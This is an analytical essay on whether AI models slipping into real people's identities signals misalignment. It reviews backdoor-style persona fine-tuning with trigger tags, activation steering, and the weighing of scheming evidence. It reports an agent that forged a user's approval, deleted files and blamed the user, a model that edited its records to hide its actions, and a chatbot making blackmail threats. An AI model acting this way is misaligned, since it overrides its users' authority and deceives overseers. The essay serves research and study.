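If β is 0.2, training multiplies the weight of a style that is right 80% of the time by about 119 and leaves the weight of a style that is never right unchanged. If the second style starts with 1% of the total weight and the first has the rest, the second's share falls to about 1 in 12,000. This supports the objection, because a persona that gets in the way of correct answers almost disappears.

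But the factor in the formula never falls below 1, so the training makes a style relatively rarer without removing it completely, except in the limit where β goes to zero. The reward also depends only on the answer. If a model solves the problem equally well while speaking as someone else, μ is the same for both speakers and the imitation stays at 1%. To remove the imitation, a developer has to reward the right identity as well as the right answer.

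This training had a modest measured effect on role-play. Oh and colleagues trained several versions of one model and scored how consistently each could stay in an assigned character. The score was 3.19 before training and 3.06 after the reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on worked solutions lowered it more, to 2.53, while adding varied personas to the prompts during reinforcement learning raised it to 3.41. The content of the training therefore mattered at least as much as whether it used reinforcement learning.

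Assistants can also still play assigned characters well enough for software to tell them apart. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports that a classifier correctly identified which of 43 assigned personas had written a post or comment in 32.6% of cases, against 2.3% by chance. Some of that accuracy may come from subject matter, since a persona with a particular interest will probably write about it. The result counters the claim that assistants have lost the ability to play characters, but it doesn't show that they do so without being instructed.

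Marks and colleagues accept that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could give the network goals that don't belong to any persona. They note that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go players from networks that had never seen a human game, so it can create goal-directed behavior without personas to draw on. Their impression was that the persona model had not become a worse guide to assistants during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though this is an informal judgment about a single year.

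A commenter suggested that reinforcement learning could instead gradually distort the Assistant until it resembles nobody in the training data. In that case, the model might slip into real people's voices less often while the developer's control over its aims weakened. The strong form's conclusion would then be true, but the slips would be poor evidence for it.

### Predictions that would separate the readings

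A February 2026 article listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* is about whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by being a "hot mess" that serves no goal at all. A model that starts speaking as someone else could be a third kind of failure. Its behavior would be coherent because it would follow a particular person's patterns, but it need not serve any goal of the model's.

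This table compares what the theory predicts with what a simple fault, such as a wrong voice setting or a corrupted signal, would probably produce.

| Test | A change of speaker | A simple fault |
|---|---|---|
| What does the output sound like? | One coherent person | Noise, a blend of voices or a damaged assistant |
| Which person does it resemble? | Someone the context makes likely, so a new user or topic changes the person | The same voice every time, or no consistent pattern |
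| Which noises trigger it? | Mostly cues that someone other than the assistant will speak | Any noise that disrupts the system enough |
| What happens on reruns? | A share of replies slip, and each stays in character | The same error recurs, or unrelated errors appear |
| What else changes? | Views, knowledge and manner | Only the voice or the pronoun |

Coherence alone is weak evidence. In Chen's test, Qwen3-Omni drifted toward a real person's voice, apparently because of an ordinary flaw in its training. A Grok that copied a sentence from one of Musk's posts would also sound coherently like Musk for that sentence, but would probably copy someone else if the topic changed.

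The last test better distinguishes between the explanations. Researchers could have the model continue from Grok's "I visited", then ask for an opinion that Musk is known to hold but that doesn't appear in the retrieved posts. If the model gave Musk's opinion more often than when it began the same answer in the third person, using the first person would have led it to adopt some of his views. If it gave his opinion no more often, copying would be the better explanation.

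Researchers could ask a voice model questions on which the user and the assistant would disagree, then compare the opinions it gives after a slip with its usual ones. The coin-flip experiment suggests that the model might speak in the user's voice but express the assistant's preferences. In that case, the theory would be right about the change of voice, but the slip would not have changed the model's aims. If the model also expressed the user's opinions, engineers could still call the slip a fault, but they could not dismiss it as irrelevant to what the model might try to do.

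## Experiments that change who a model takes itself to be

Outsiders can't rerun the Grok thread or the GPT-4o tests, but they can deliberately try to make a model change identity, count how often they succeed, and check what else changes along with the name.

### Ninety facts about Hitler

The closest laboratory equivalent of the Grok case is an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in December 2025 in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In 90 examples, a user asked a personal question and the assistant gave an answer that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favorite composer. Each answer was harmless and none named Hitler, but together they fit hardly anyone else. The other 3,000 examples were ordinary instructions and math problems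 with normal answers.

The 90 personal questions also came with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the training and asked the resulting models for their name in that format. About 31% of the answers contained "Hitler". The models also gave misaligned answers to 11% of a set of unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the questions didn't use the format, the researchers found nothing unusual.

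Neither the user nor a system prompt had asked the model to imitate Hitler, so the imitation was unprompted in the first two senses. It is borderline in the strictest sense because the training rewarded first-person answers that fit him, although the examples did not include his name or the harmful views.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried to prevent the effect by training ten new models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They hoped this would tie the odd answers to that instruction and leave the default assistant unchanged. One model still adopted the persona with no system prompt, and the researchers left it out of the later tests. All the tests in this table used the tagged format.

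| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers naming Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 31% |
| "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | None | At most 1% in seven of the ten models |
| The same | The same | Nearly 100% |
| The same | "When roleplaying, be funny!" | From 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

The model imitated Hitler at a substantial rate even when the system prompt gave the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", presumably because the wording resembled the training prompt. A person who read only that system prompt would have had no reason to expect an imitation. A different training prompt, which asked for the kind of answer a well-known 20th-century person might give, worked much better. After training with that prompt, the model imitated Hitler only when the test prompt was very similar to it.

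How far narrow training spreads may be fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models showed a trained behavior inside the subject they had trained on and outside it. The two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate inside),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches out differences between rates near 0% or 100%. Models from the Qwen and Llama families fell on the same line. Training for less time mostly moved a model down the line, so the behavior spread less because the model had learned less of it. For unsafe behavior, training only the later layers of the network made the line shallower. The study covers behavior and character traits, so it remains open whether a name would spread in the same way.

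### The same facts in a prompt

In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) got models to answer as Hitler without fine-tuning. They put some of the questions and answers about Hitler into the context and then asked the model who it was. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, went from mostly answering as an assistant to mostly answering as Hitler at around six facts, and almost always answered as Hitler by 15. GPT-4.1's rate of answering as Hitler leveled off at about 90%. On 38 other questions, Llama's average alignment score fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100.

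The speaker-mixture theory predicts a sudden switch of this kind. If each fact is r times more probable from Hitler than from the assistant, then after k facts

odds of Hitler = starting odds × rᵏ.

Suppose r is 5, as in the earlier cough example. If the odds are even after six facts, they must have started at 1 to 5⁶, or 1 to 15,625. The probability of Hitler would be about 4% after four facts and 96% after eight. The value of r is invented, and real facts would overlap and differ in strength, but the calculation shows how a model's answer could stay the same through several cues and then change after one or two more.

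The method works much better for famous characters than for obscure ones. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried it on Llama with 15 other characters, ten historical figures and five generic types such as a Victorian spiritualist. With 32 facts, Llama answered identity questions in character 50% of the time on average. The rate was 80% to 100% for famous characters and zero for obscure ones. With four facts, the average was 0.3%.

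Berczi and colleagues also got almost no effect from putting up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or old-fashioned bird names in the prompt, although Betley's team had changed models' behavior by fine-tuning on such examples. Prompting apparently works only if the pretraining material describes the character well. Unlike Musk, a product tester would not meet that condition, so this mechanism can't explain GPT-4o's slips.

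A commenter on Berczi and colleagues' post raised a more serious objection. When the commenter put 15 of the facts in a user message, Llama often treated them as a puzzle and replied that the user seemed to be building a profile of someone. The researchers had seen the same thing and conceded that the prompt method is "largely role-play". If a model takes the facts as a hint that the user wants it to play a character, it is closer to following an unstated instruction than to imitating someone unprompted.

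Fine-tuned models are harder to explain that way. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the 90 facts alone, without tags, and it answered as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% after five. They then added reminders to the context, such as an answer explaining that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses. The reminders recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes, but only 14% after five.

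A version trained with tags answered tagged questions as Hitler 60% of the time. Reminders that it was an AI cut that rate to zero when they were also tagged, but raised it to 72% when they weren't. A general instruction to remain an AI assistant could therefore fail if it doesn't resemble the context that triggers the other character.

### How deep the change goes

A model that gives Hitler's name as its own may have adopted his outlook, or it may be producing words associated with him. Two later studies suggest that the change is often shallow.

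Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. They scaled the probes' scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They then tested claims that a historical figure would have believed but are now known to be false, such as Darwin's likely belief that light travels through an invisible "aether".

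| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of false claims toward "true" | Defended a false claim when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in a historical figure's character | 0.05 | 14% |
| A longer procedure designed to instill a character | 0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The researchers used different false claims for the last row, and its shift of 0.28 is for the claims about historical atrocities. The first row is the most relevant to imitation. After that training, models given a system prompt naming the character answered identity questions in character 98% of the time. But they usually gave up the character's false beliefs when someone questioned them, often while still speaking in character.

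A model can therefore change its name and manner completely while its internal representation of facts barely changes. The probes may partly track how plausible a statement sounds, and they measure beliefs about the world, not aims. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't apply them to the Hitler model. Berczi and colleagues say their early experiments suggest that fine-tuned characters affect a model more deeply than prompted ones.

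Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tested the Hitler model in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found that it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?" They conclude that the model brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in any context, rather than having a coherent Hitler persona. Training with the tags didn't prevent this confusion, which still appeared whenever the tags were present.

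That is a strong objection to saying that the model became Hitler, because a change of speaker should alter the answer to only one of those questions. The model may instead have learned that it is in a document about Hitler, with the roles left unclear. The fine-tuning hadn't simply damaged the model, which scored 95% on a test of school mathematics afterwards, compared with 94% before. The confusion could still harm users, because a model that mixes up its subject and its speaker might well write "I" in an answer about somebody else, as Grok did.

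The wider study asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, and counted the incompatible positions in its answers. Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and most of the specially fine-tuned models were much less consistent. One of these, trained on answers about defecation, claimed in one reply to have "the entire persona and style of Taylor Swift".

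Ordinary GPT-4.1 described itself the same way all 20 times. This is reassuring, but with only 20 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues changed models' identities by altering their internal activity directly. They first had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles ranging from editor to ghost. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role. For every role, the researchers averaged the internal activity over the answers that were in character. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers and then subtracted:

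v = (average activity as the assistant) − (average activity across the roles).

The result, v, is the Assistant Axis, a direction in the model's activity that runs from other characters toward the assistant. As a check, Lu and colleagues calculated the main direction in which the role averages differed. It was similar to v, even though the calculation didn't use the assistant's answers.

The researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of v to its activity h while it writes, which gives h + αv. A positive α pushes the model toward the assistant, and a negative α pushes it away.

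They tested this with 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. A system prompt assigned the role, and a question such as "What is your name?" followed. Without steering, the models typically took on the job but still described themselves as AI. When the researchers steered them away from the assistant, all three more often claimed to be something else:

- Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human.
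- Llama was the most likely to abandon the assistant identity, and it claimed human and nonhuman identities about equally often.
- Gemma seldom claimed to be human and preferred nonhuman identities.

In the role of an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. The prompt had requested the occupation, but the model invented the name and the life story. The scoring had no category for real people. Steering away from the assistant therefore resembles the case of Claudius and its blazer more than Grok's answer as Musk. It shows that a model can lose its assistant identity without adopting a real person's.

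Part of the axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues also applied it to two models that had only been pretrained. When they steered these models toward the assistant end and had them complete "My job is to", the models increasingly described supportive human work such as counseling or consulting. Post-training seems to have built the assistant partly out of helpful human characters that the model could already produce.

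### What causes drift, and what limits it

Models also moved along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

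The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This fits a model inferring its character afresh from the context better than it fits a slow, steady loss of identity. The messages that caused the most drift pressed the model to reflect on itself, revealed emotional distress or asked it to write in a particular author's voice. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept its position stable.

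Drift from the assistant persona made harmful answers more likely but did not determine them. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role, even though both were about equally far from the assistant persona.

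To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum value, τ, for a model's position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position, with v scaled to length 1. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3 units of v to raise the position to 5. If the position is already 7, nothing changes. On prompts that used a character to get around a model's safeguards, enforcing this minimum cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

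Lu and colleagues applied the limit to Qwen and Llama, and measured harm rather than false claims to be human. The limit would probably reduce such claims, but it might not stop an imitation that stays close to the assistant's usual manner. For example, Grok's answer about Epstein read like an ordinary Grok summary apart from the pronouns, so its position on such an axis might have been normal.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) built a direction similar to the axis but used it only as a scale, because nothing guarantees that a unique assistant direction exists. It found that some internal features that switch a model between writing as an assistant and writing a story also move it along this scale. Moving away from the assistant along the axis may therefore partly mean switching to a different kind of text, and only indirectly to a different person. The same could be true of the Hitler model, which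 mixed up who was who.

The models in the axis study were fairly small and did no step-by-step reasoning. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models using records of real coding sessions. They copied a session's state at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the trained assistant.

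After one long session of real work, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did after filler. For example, a model that might explain after filler that it had no preferences chose Python after the session. The drop appeared by the first point tested and did not grow after that. In a September 2026 extension, the drop was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6, so newer models are not uniformly more stable.

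These scores depend heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions that Ding and colleagues collected, the average score rose according to some of the five judge models and fell according to others. Answers to direct questions about identity hardly changed. A model that says it likes Python is still speaking as the assistant, so the study is better evidence about manner than about imitation.

### Telling a model which system it is

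A single line in a prompt can also change what a model favors. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names beside each. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 overwhelmingly matched their own names with the pleasant words and a competitor's with the unpleasant ones.

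The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The website adds a system prompt that apparently tells the model it is ChatGPT, and the API doesn't. Without such a prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had so little information about their identity that both answered "Claude 2.0" when the researchers asked which version of Claude they were.

Lehr and colleagues then added one line that named either the model itself or a competitor. The table shows the share of words that a model matched in favor of the first name in each pair. A share of 50% means no preference.

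| Model and pair of names | Given its true identity | Given the competitor's identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT or Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI or Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o: Sam Altman or Dario Amodei | 80% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini or GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Sundar Pichai or Sam Altman | 96% | 95% |

Altman, Amodei and Pichai head OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The preference followed the assigned name even when that name was false. It also followed "Kingo", the name of a model the researchers had made up.

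The effect carried over to practical judgments. The researchers asked the models to rate job candidates who had praised one AI model or another, as well as security software and medical chatbots built on these models. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the ratings favored the option linked to the assigned identity. The differences were usually less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but telling the models to be neutral barely reduced them.

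The line "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce a preference for ChatGPT, so merely mentioning a name did not have the same effect. Lehr and colleagues also argue that role-play can't explain the results, since the bias persisted when the models were told to be neutral. That argument is weaker, because a model could play Gemini while trying to be neutral and still reproduce the associations that come with the part. But the models also matched words like "me" with pleasant words when they had no system prompt, so they didn't need an assigned role to favor themselves.

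The study is relevant to unprompted imitation mainly as direct evidence that a model's identity can depend on a single sentence, and that its other preferences can change with that identity. This makes it more plausible that Grok 4 inferred whose opinion to give from who built it. But the effect was strong for companies and much weaker for their chief executives, whose fame seemed to matter more. Slightly favoring Altman in a word task is also very different from adopting his opinions, and even more different from writing in the first person as Altman.

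### From a mechanism to a deployed case

These researchers all deliberately changed a model's training, internal activity or context. Their results show that a mechanism exists, but not that it caused any slip in a deployed product. Neither xAI nor OpenAI is known to have trained a model on 90 disguised facts about one person or to have steered a released model away from its assistant persona. All the experiments used text, so they provide little evidence about how reliably a voice model keeps its voice.

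The prompt experiments are the closest match to conditions that may have existed in the Grok thread, where a search could have returned several first-person posts by someone as famous as Musk. But there are important differences. Berczi and colleagues gave the model questions and answers about "you" and then asked who it was, while Grok was asked about Musk by name. Search results are also material supplied to a model, much like the user's message that Llama recognized as a puzzle.

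An experiment on an open model could narrow that gap. Researchers could give the model search results containing a public figure's own posts, ask it a factual question about that person, and count the first-person answers. They could then vary the number of posts, rewrite them in the third person, and repeat the test with someone less famous. A sharp rise in first-person answers after a certain number of posts would resemble the switch seen in Llama after about six facts about Hitler, but under more realistic conditions.

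## How far the cases support the alignment reading

The quickest argument that the two central cases show an alignment problem is by elimination: no user asked for the imitation, so it was not misuse and must be an alignment problem.

The absence of a user request mostly rules out misuse, since Shah and colleagues define misuse as requiring a user who intends harm. OpenAI's testers were looking for faults, but they did not ask to hear their own voices, and the person who asked Grok about Epstein mentioned Musk only as the subject of the question. A hidden instruction in Grok's search results could still make that case misuse by a third party, but nobody has found one.

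Ruling out misuse doesn't show that an imitation is an alignment problem, because an ordinary malfunction or an instruction from the developer can also produce an imitation that no user wanted. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes misalignment as behavior that can occur "even without misuse by malicious actors", but this doesn't mean that all behavior without misuse is misaligned.

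Ruling out misuse makes each remaining explanation more likely but leaves their relative odds unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before looking at a case someone gives misuse a 70% chance of being the cause, plain malfunction 15%, developer steering 10% and a weakly fixed persona 5%. Once misuse is ruled out, the other three rise to 50%, 33% and 17%. The chance of a weakly fixed persona has more than tripled, but malfunction is still three times as likely.

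This calculation works only if the candidates are mutually exclusive, so each is defined more narrowly here than the reading it comes from. A plain malfunction is a fault that leaves the assistant persona in place, such as a wrong voice setting or a pronoun copied from a source. A persona is weakly fixed if another speaker can displace it.

The weak form of the alignment reading does not depend on which of those two is right. It requires only that training left an unwanted tendency in the model, and a tendency to copy pronouns would qualify. The evidence for GPT-4o is fairly direct, since OpenAI describes the fault as a weakness that remains in the model after training on preset voices. The Grok answer is weaker evidence because an unpublished prompt or an employee could have produced it. The strong form also requires evidence about the assistant's character and about what a more capable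 model would do.

### How much a slip should change anyone's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a slip supports a weakly fixed persona, and Bayes' rule gives the resulting change in belief:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the probability of seeing a slip is 0.9 if the persona is weakly fixed and 0.6 if the system merely has ordinary faults. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so someone who started at even odds should now put the probability of a weakly fixed persona at 60%. If the probability of a slip under ordinary faults were only 0.1, the ratio would be 9 and the probability of a weakly fixed persona would rise to 90%.

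| Belief in a weakly fixed persona beforehand | After evidence with a ratio of 1.5 | After evidence with a ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% |

These probabilities are only illustrative, but the one for malfunction should not be set very low, because in some settings an ordinary fault could easily look like the imitation of a real person. In a conversation between two speakers, the user's voice is the only one in the recent audio apart from the model's own, so a model that picks the wrong voice will quite likely pick the user's. Similarly, a chatbot that summarizes a public figure's posts is working from first-person text, and could carry the first person into its summary by mistake.

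*Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, an online discussion, applies the same test to the more alarming claim that models hide their real goals. The test is whether the observations used to support the claim are much more probable if it is true than if it is false.

Comparing only two explanations can also exaggerate how strongly a case supports one of them. For Grok, developer steering is a serious third explanation, and an instruction to write in Musk's style might produce a slip about as readily as a weakly fixed persona would. If the three explanations start out equally likely, and the probability of a slip is 0.9 under a weakly fixed persona, 0.9 under steering and 0.6 under malfunction, then a slip raises the probability of the persona explanation only from 33% to 37.5%.

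The ratio also depends on how people found the slip. Suppose a chatbot with a weakly fixed persona speaks as someone else once in 100,000 replies, and a chatbot with only ordinary faults does so once in a million. If a researcher picked one reply at random and it contained a slip, the ratio would be 10. But the public saw the Epstein answer because it stood out among Grok's posts, which Tenbarge estimates at roughly 15.5 million. Over that many posts, the first chatbot would slip about 155 times and the second about 16 times. Both would almost certainly slip at least once, so the fact that a slip occurred has a ratio of about 1. The number of slips would distinguish the two chatbots, but nobody outside xAI can count them.

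The likelihood ratios of weak cases can be multiplied together only if the cases are independent and concern the same model. Under those conditions, two slips with a ratio of 1.5 each would combine to 2.25, and ten would combine to about 58, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 98%. But GPT-4o and Grok are different systems from different companies, so a weakly fixed persona in one is limited evidence about the other. And if people collect slips because they are striking, the collection will grow whichever explanation is true.

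### Observations that would count for more

Details that a plain malfunction would rarely produce have higher ratios than the slip itself. One example would be the change of opinions already suggested as a test, where a model that has slipped into a real person's identity then gives that person's views. If the probability of such a change is 0.45 with a weakly fixed persona and 0.05 with a malfunction, the ratio is 9. No one has published such a test of GPT-4o or Grok.

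A model might also slip more often when slipping helps it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected incidents in which X users reported AI systems acting deceptively or against instructions. In one, Claude was working on a website and wrote itself an authorization that ended "Please deploy". It then put the site online, deleting files as it did so. When the user objected, Claude replied that the user had written the message.

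If the report is accurate, Claude imitated its user unprompted and acted on the result. Confusion about whose turn it was would explain much of this behavior, which weakens it as evidence of a bad motive. A model that continues the conversation as the user will write what users usually write at that point, which is often permission to go ahead. Once the message appeared in the record as the user's, Claude's later claim about it could have been an honest mistake.

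Counting would separate these explanations better than the drama of a single case. Suppose real users approve 70% of the time when an agent asks whether to proceed, so a merely confused model would also write approvals about 70% of the time. Suppose a model whose own preferences affected the invented messages would write approvals 95% of the time. If 19 of 20 invented messages were approvals, the ratio would be

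(0.95 / 0.70)¹⁹ × (0.05 / 0.30) ≈ 55.

Attempts to hide what happened can also have a high ratio. Scientific American reported that Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless when people challenged it. An accidental slip would be unlikely to lead to that. The cover-up is evidence that a model will deceive people to complete a task, but not that its persona is weakly fixed, because Mythos 5 seems to have kept the same aim throughout and used its invented people as tools.

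The strong form of the alignment reading combines two claims: that a model can slip out of its assistant character, and that it can act on aims its developer did not choose. The voice and Grok slips bear on the first claim, and the security test bears on the second. No published case from ordinary use shows a model slipping into a real person's identity and then pursuing that person's aims.

A weakly fixed persona would become less probable if, for example, xAI found in its logs that Grok had just retrieved a first-person statement by Musk containing the same details. If that finding had a probability of 20% given a weakly fixed persona and 80% given plain copying, the likelihood ratio would be 0.25, and the probability of a weakly fixed persona would fall from 60% to 27%.

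### What anecdotes can establish

Researchers have had a similar argument about scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan for the first time, and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But researchers had not worked out how often an impressive pair of signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

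Grok's "I visited" is the same kind of evidence as "water bird". It is a striking output that someone noticed among a huge number of unremarkable ones, with no estimate of how often ordinary error would produce it.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that perfect behavior is a poor null hypothesis (the default explanation an experiment tries to rule out), because randomness in a model's inputs and outputs will sometimes produce bad results without bad intent. One of their examples is a study of cheating at chess whose definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which might simply be bad moves. The voice tests have a similar gap, because Kyutai did not run its speaker comparison on recordings of two people talking.

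They also compare an AI's misbehavior to a tennis player calling an opponent's serve out when it was in. One bad call doesn't show whether the player cheated or made a mistake, so an observer has to see whether it keeps happening. GPT-4o's slip recurred, since OpenAI refers to "instances" of it, but xAI has not reported whether Grok's did.

Some researchers who study scheming think the criticism is too broad. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Sören Mindermann, who worked on one of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticize, points out that the faults do not apply to every paper, as the critics acknowledge. Mindermann also argues that the field needs fast exploratory work alongside slower, more rigorous studies because AI capabilities change quickly. Aengus Lynch, that study's lead author, defends extreme demonstrations as a way to show people what the risks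 look like.

A single case can also refute a claim that something never happens. If a developer promised that its voice model would use only the preset voices, one genuine recording of the model speaking in a user's voice would disprove it. The GPT-4o clip is good evidence of that kind. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right questions for safety are how likely a behavior is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it. OpenAI has partly answered the second question by reporting a correlation between slips and inaudible messages. All three questions are open for the Epstein answer.

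Slips have an advantage over many of the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues criticize. In those experiments, researchers often wrote elaborate fictional scenarios that left the model few harmless ways to reach its goal, whereas nobody designed the Epstein question to make Grok speak as Musk. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make a similar case for using records of real conversations, which also avoid the risk that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

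Their study shows how much filtering such records need. They collected 3,391,950 posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026, and an AI model discarded almost 95% of them. A stronger model scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9. Only 895 scored 5 or higher, which the researchers merged into 698 distinct incidents related to scheming. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5 and only one scored 8. On a sample of 52 posts, the scoring model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

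But even this much larger collection is not enough to answer Orallo's questions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that transcripts cannot show how common a behavior is, what caused it, or whether it reflects a lasting tendency. For that, they would need to know how many times a model could have misbehaved but did not. They found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first, but only 1.7 times as many posts reporting possible scheming. This could mean that models had become more inclined to scheme, that more people were using AI agents, or that users had become better at documenting incidents.

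Their total is not a count of unprompted imitation either. The scoring model had instructions to choose "mundane error" in doubtful cases, so it would probably have given an answer like Grok's a low score.

People also share some slips far more than others. A chatbot that speaks about a sex offender as if it were a famous billionaire is far more likely to attract attention than one that briefly writes "I" in a summary about a local councilor. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to check 14 viral incidents by hand to avoid counting repeated reports, and they warn that incident databases built from news stories overrepresent novel and emotive cases. Models will seem to imitate mostly celebrities if those are the cases people mostly share.

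Records can also disappear. Grok's answer was deleted and survives only in copies that people made beforehand. Shaffer Shane and colleagues trust screenshots less than public links to a conversation, because users can't alter the conversation behind a link. Slips deleted before anyone copies them are missing from the evidence, as are slips in private chats that users don't report.

Developers could fill many of these gaps from their own logs. But Bengio and colleagues note that much of what AI companies know about their products is proprietary, and that commercial considerations often make it hard to share.

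Because uncontrolled AI could be catastrophic, some people would accept weaker evidence of scheming to act before it is too late. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the possible consequences should not change how anyone assesses the evidence. They can still change how much evidence a precaution requires. If a test takes 1 unit of resources and would avert a loss of 20 units if the worry is correct, it is worth running at any probability above 5%. A developer could therefore have good reason to investigate a weakly fixed persona even if it believes the slip was probably a malfunction.

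### When the developer has fixed the fault

One reason to dismiss such incidents is that developers usually fix them. A pseudonymous forum commenter, suspected spinozist, sorts well-known cases of AI misbehavior into three groups. Developers fixed some technically, including the threats made by Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Some were predictable results of a developer's clashing incentives, and the commenter puts Grok's "MechaHitler" episode in both of these groups. The rest would not be hard to fix, because existing models vary a lot in how much they show the behavior. But the commenter worries that people would dismiss similar behavior in much more powerful systems, where it could be catastrophic.

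How informative a repair is depends on what the developer repaired. OpenAI's classifier and xAI's new prompt lines leave the models' underlying tendencies in place, so the behavior could return if the same models ran without these additions.

Unlike a filter, Kyutai's training method changes the model itself. If it made slips rarer under conditions that the training had not covered, that would be good evidence that the tendency was shallow. With retraining alone, PersonaPlex failed a similar test, because its voice drifted again in longer conversations. To show that it has solved the problem, a developer should report the rate of slips with the filter turned off.

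### When the harm was small

Nobody is known to have lost money or been hurt because GPT-4o copied a tester's voice, and Grok admitted its mistake within a day. But alignment concerns what a system tends to do as well as the damage it has done. A chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user did so only in words, but Bengio and colleagues call it misaligned because nobody intended such messages. They add that it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow more harmful behavior.

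The same tendency can have very different effects depending on where an AI system runs. Bengio and colleagues list as factors the importance of the other systems it touches, the resources it can reach and the actions it is allowed to take. A voice assistant that briefly speaks as its user is unsettling, but a coding agent that writes as its user, as Claude reportedly did, can end up deleting files.

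This reply works better for the weak form than for the strong one. The survey *AI Alignment* breaks the largest risks into four parts: people build superintelligent systems, those systems pursue large-scale goals, the goals conflict with human intentions, and humanity loses control as a result. A slip is evidence about the third part at most. If it raised someone's estimate of that part from 20% to 24% and didn't change the others, their estimate of the combined risk would rise by a fifth, for example from 1% to 1.2%.

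### When the model may have followed its owner

If xAI told Grok to write like Musk, Grok may have been doing roughly what its developer wanted in its answer, which is little evidence that it had aims of its own. The case does raise the question of whose intentions a model should be aligned with.

The people involved in the Epstein answer had different interests. The user wanted to know what evidence existed and got an answer that seemed to come from the person under discussion. Other readers had an interest in knowing whose statement they were reading. The answer made Musk appear to say things he may never have written, on a subject where wording matters a great deal. xAI's wishes are the hardest to establish because the disputed line about emulating Musk is unconfirmed.

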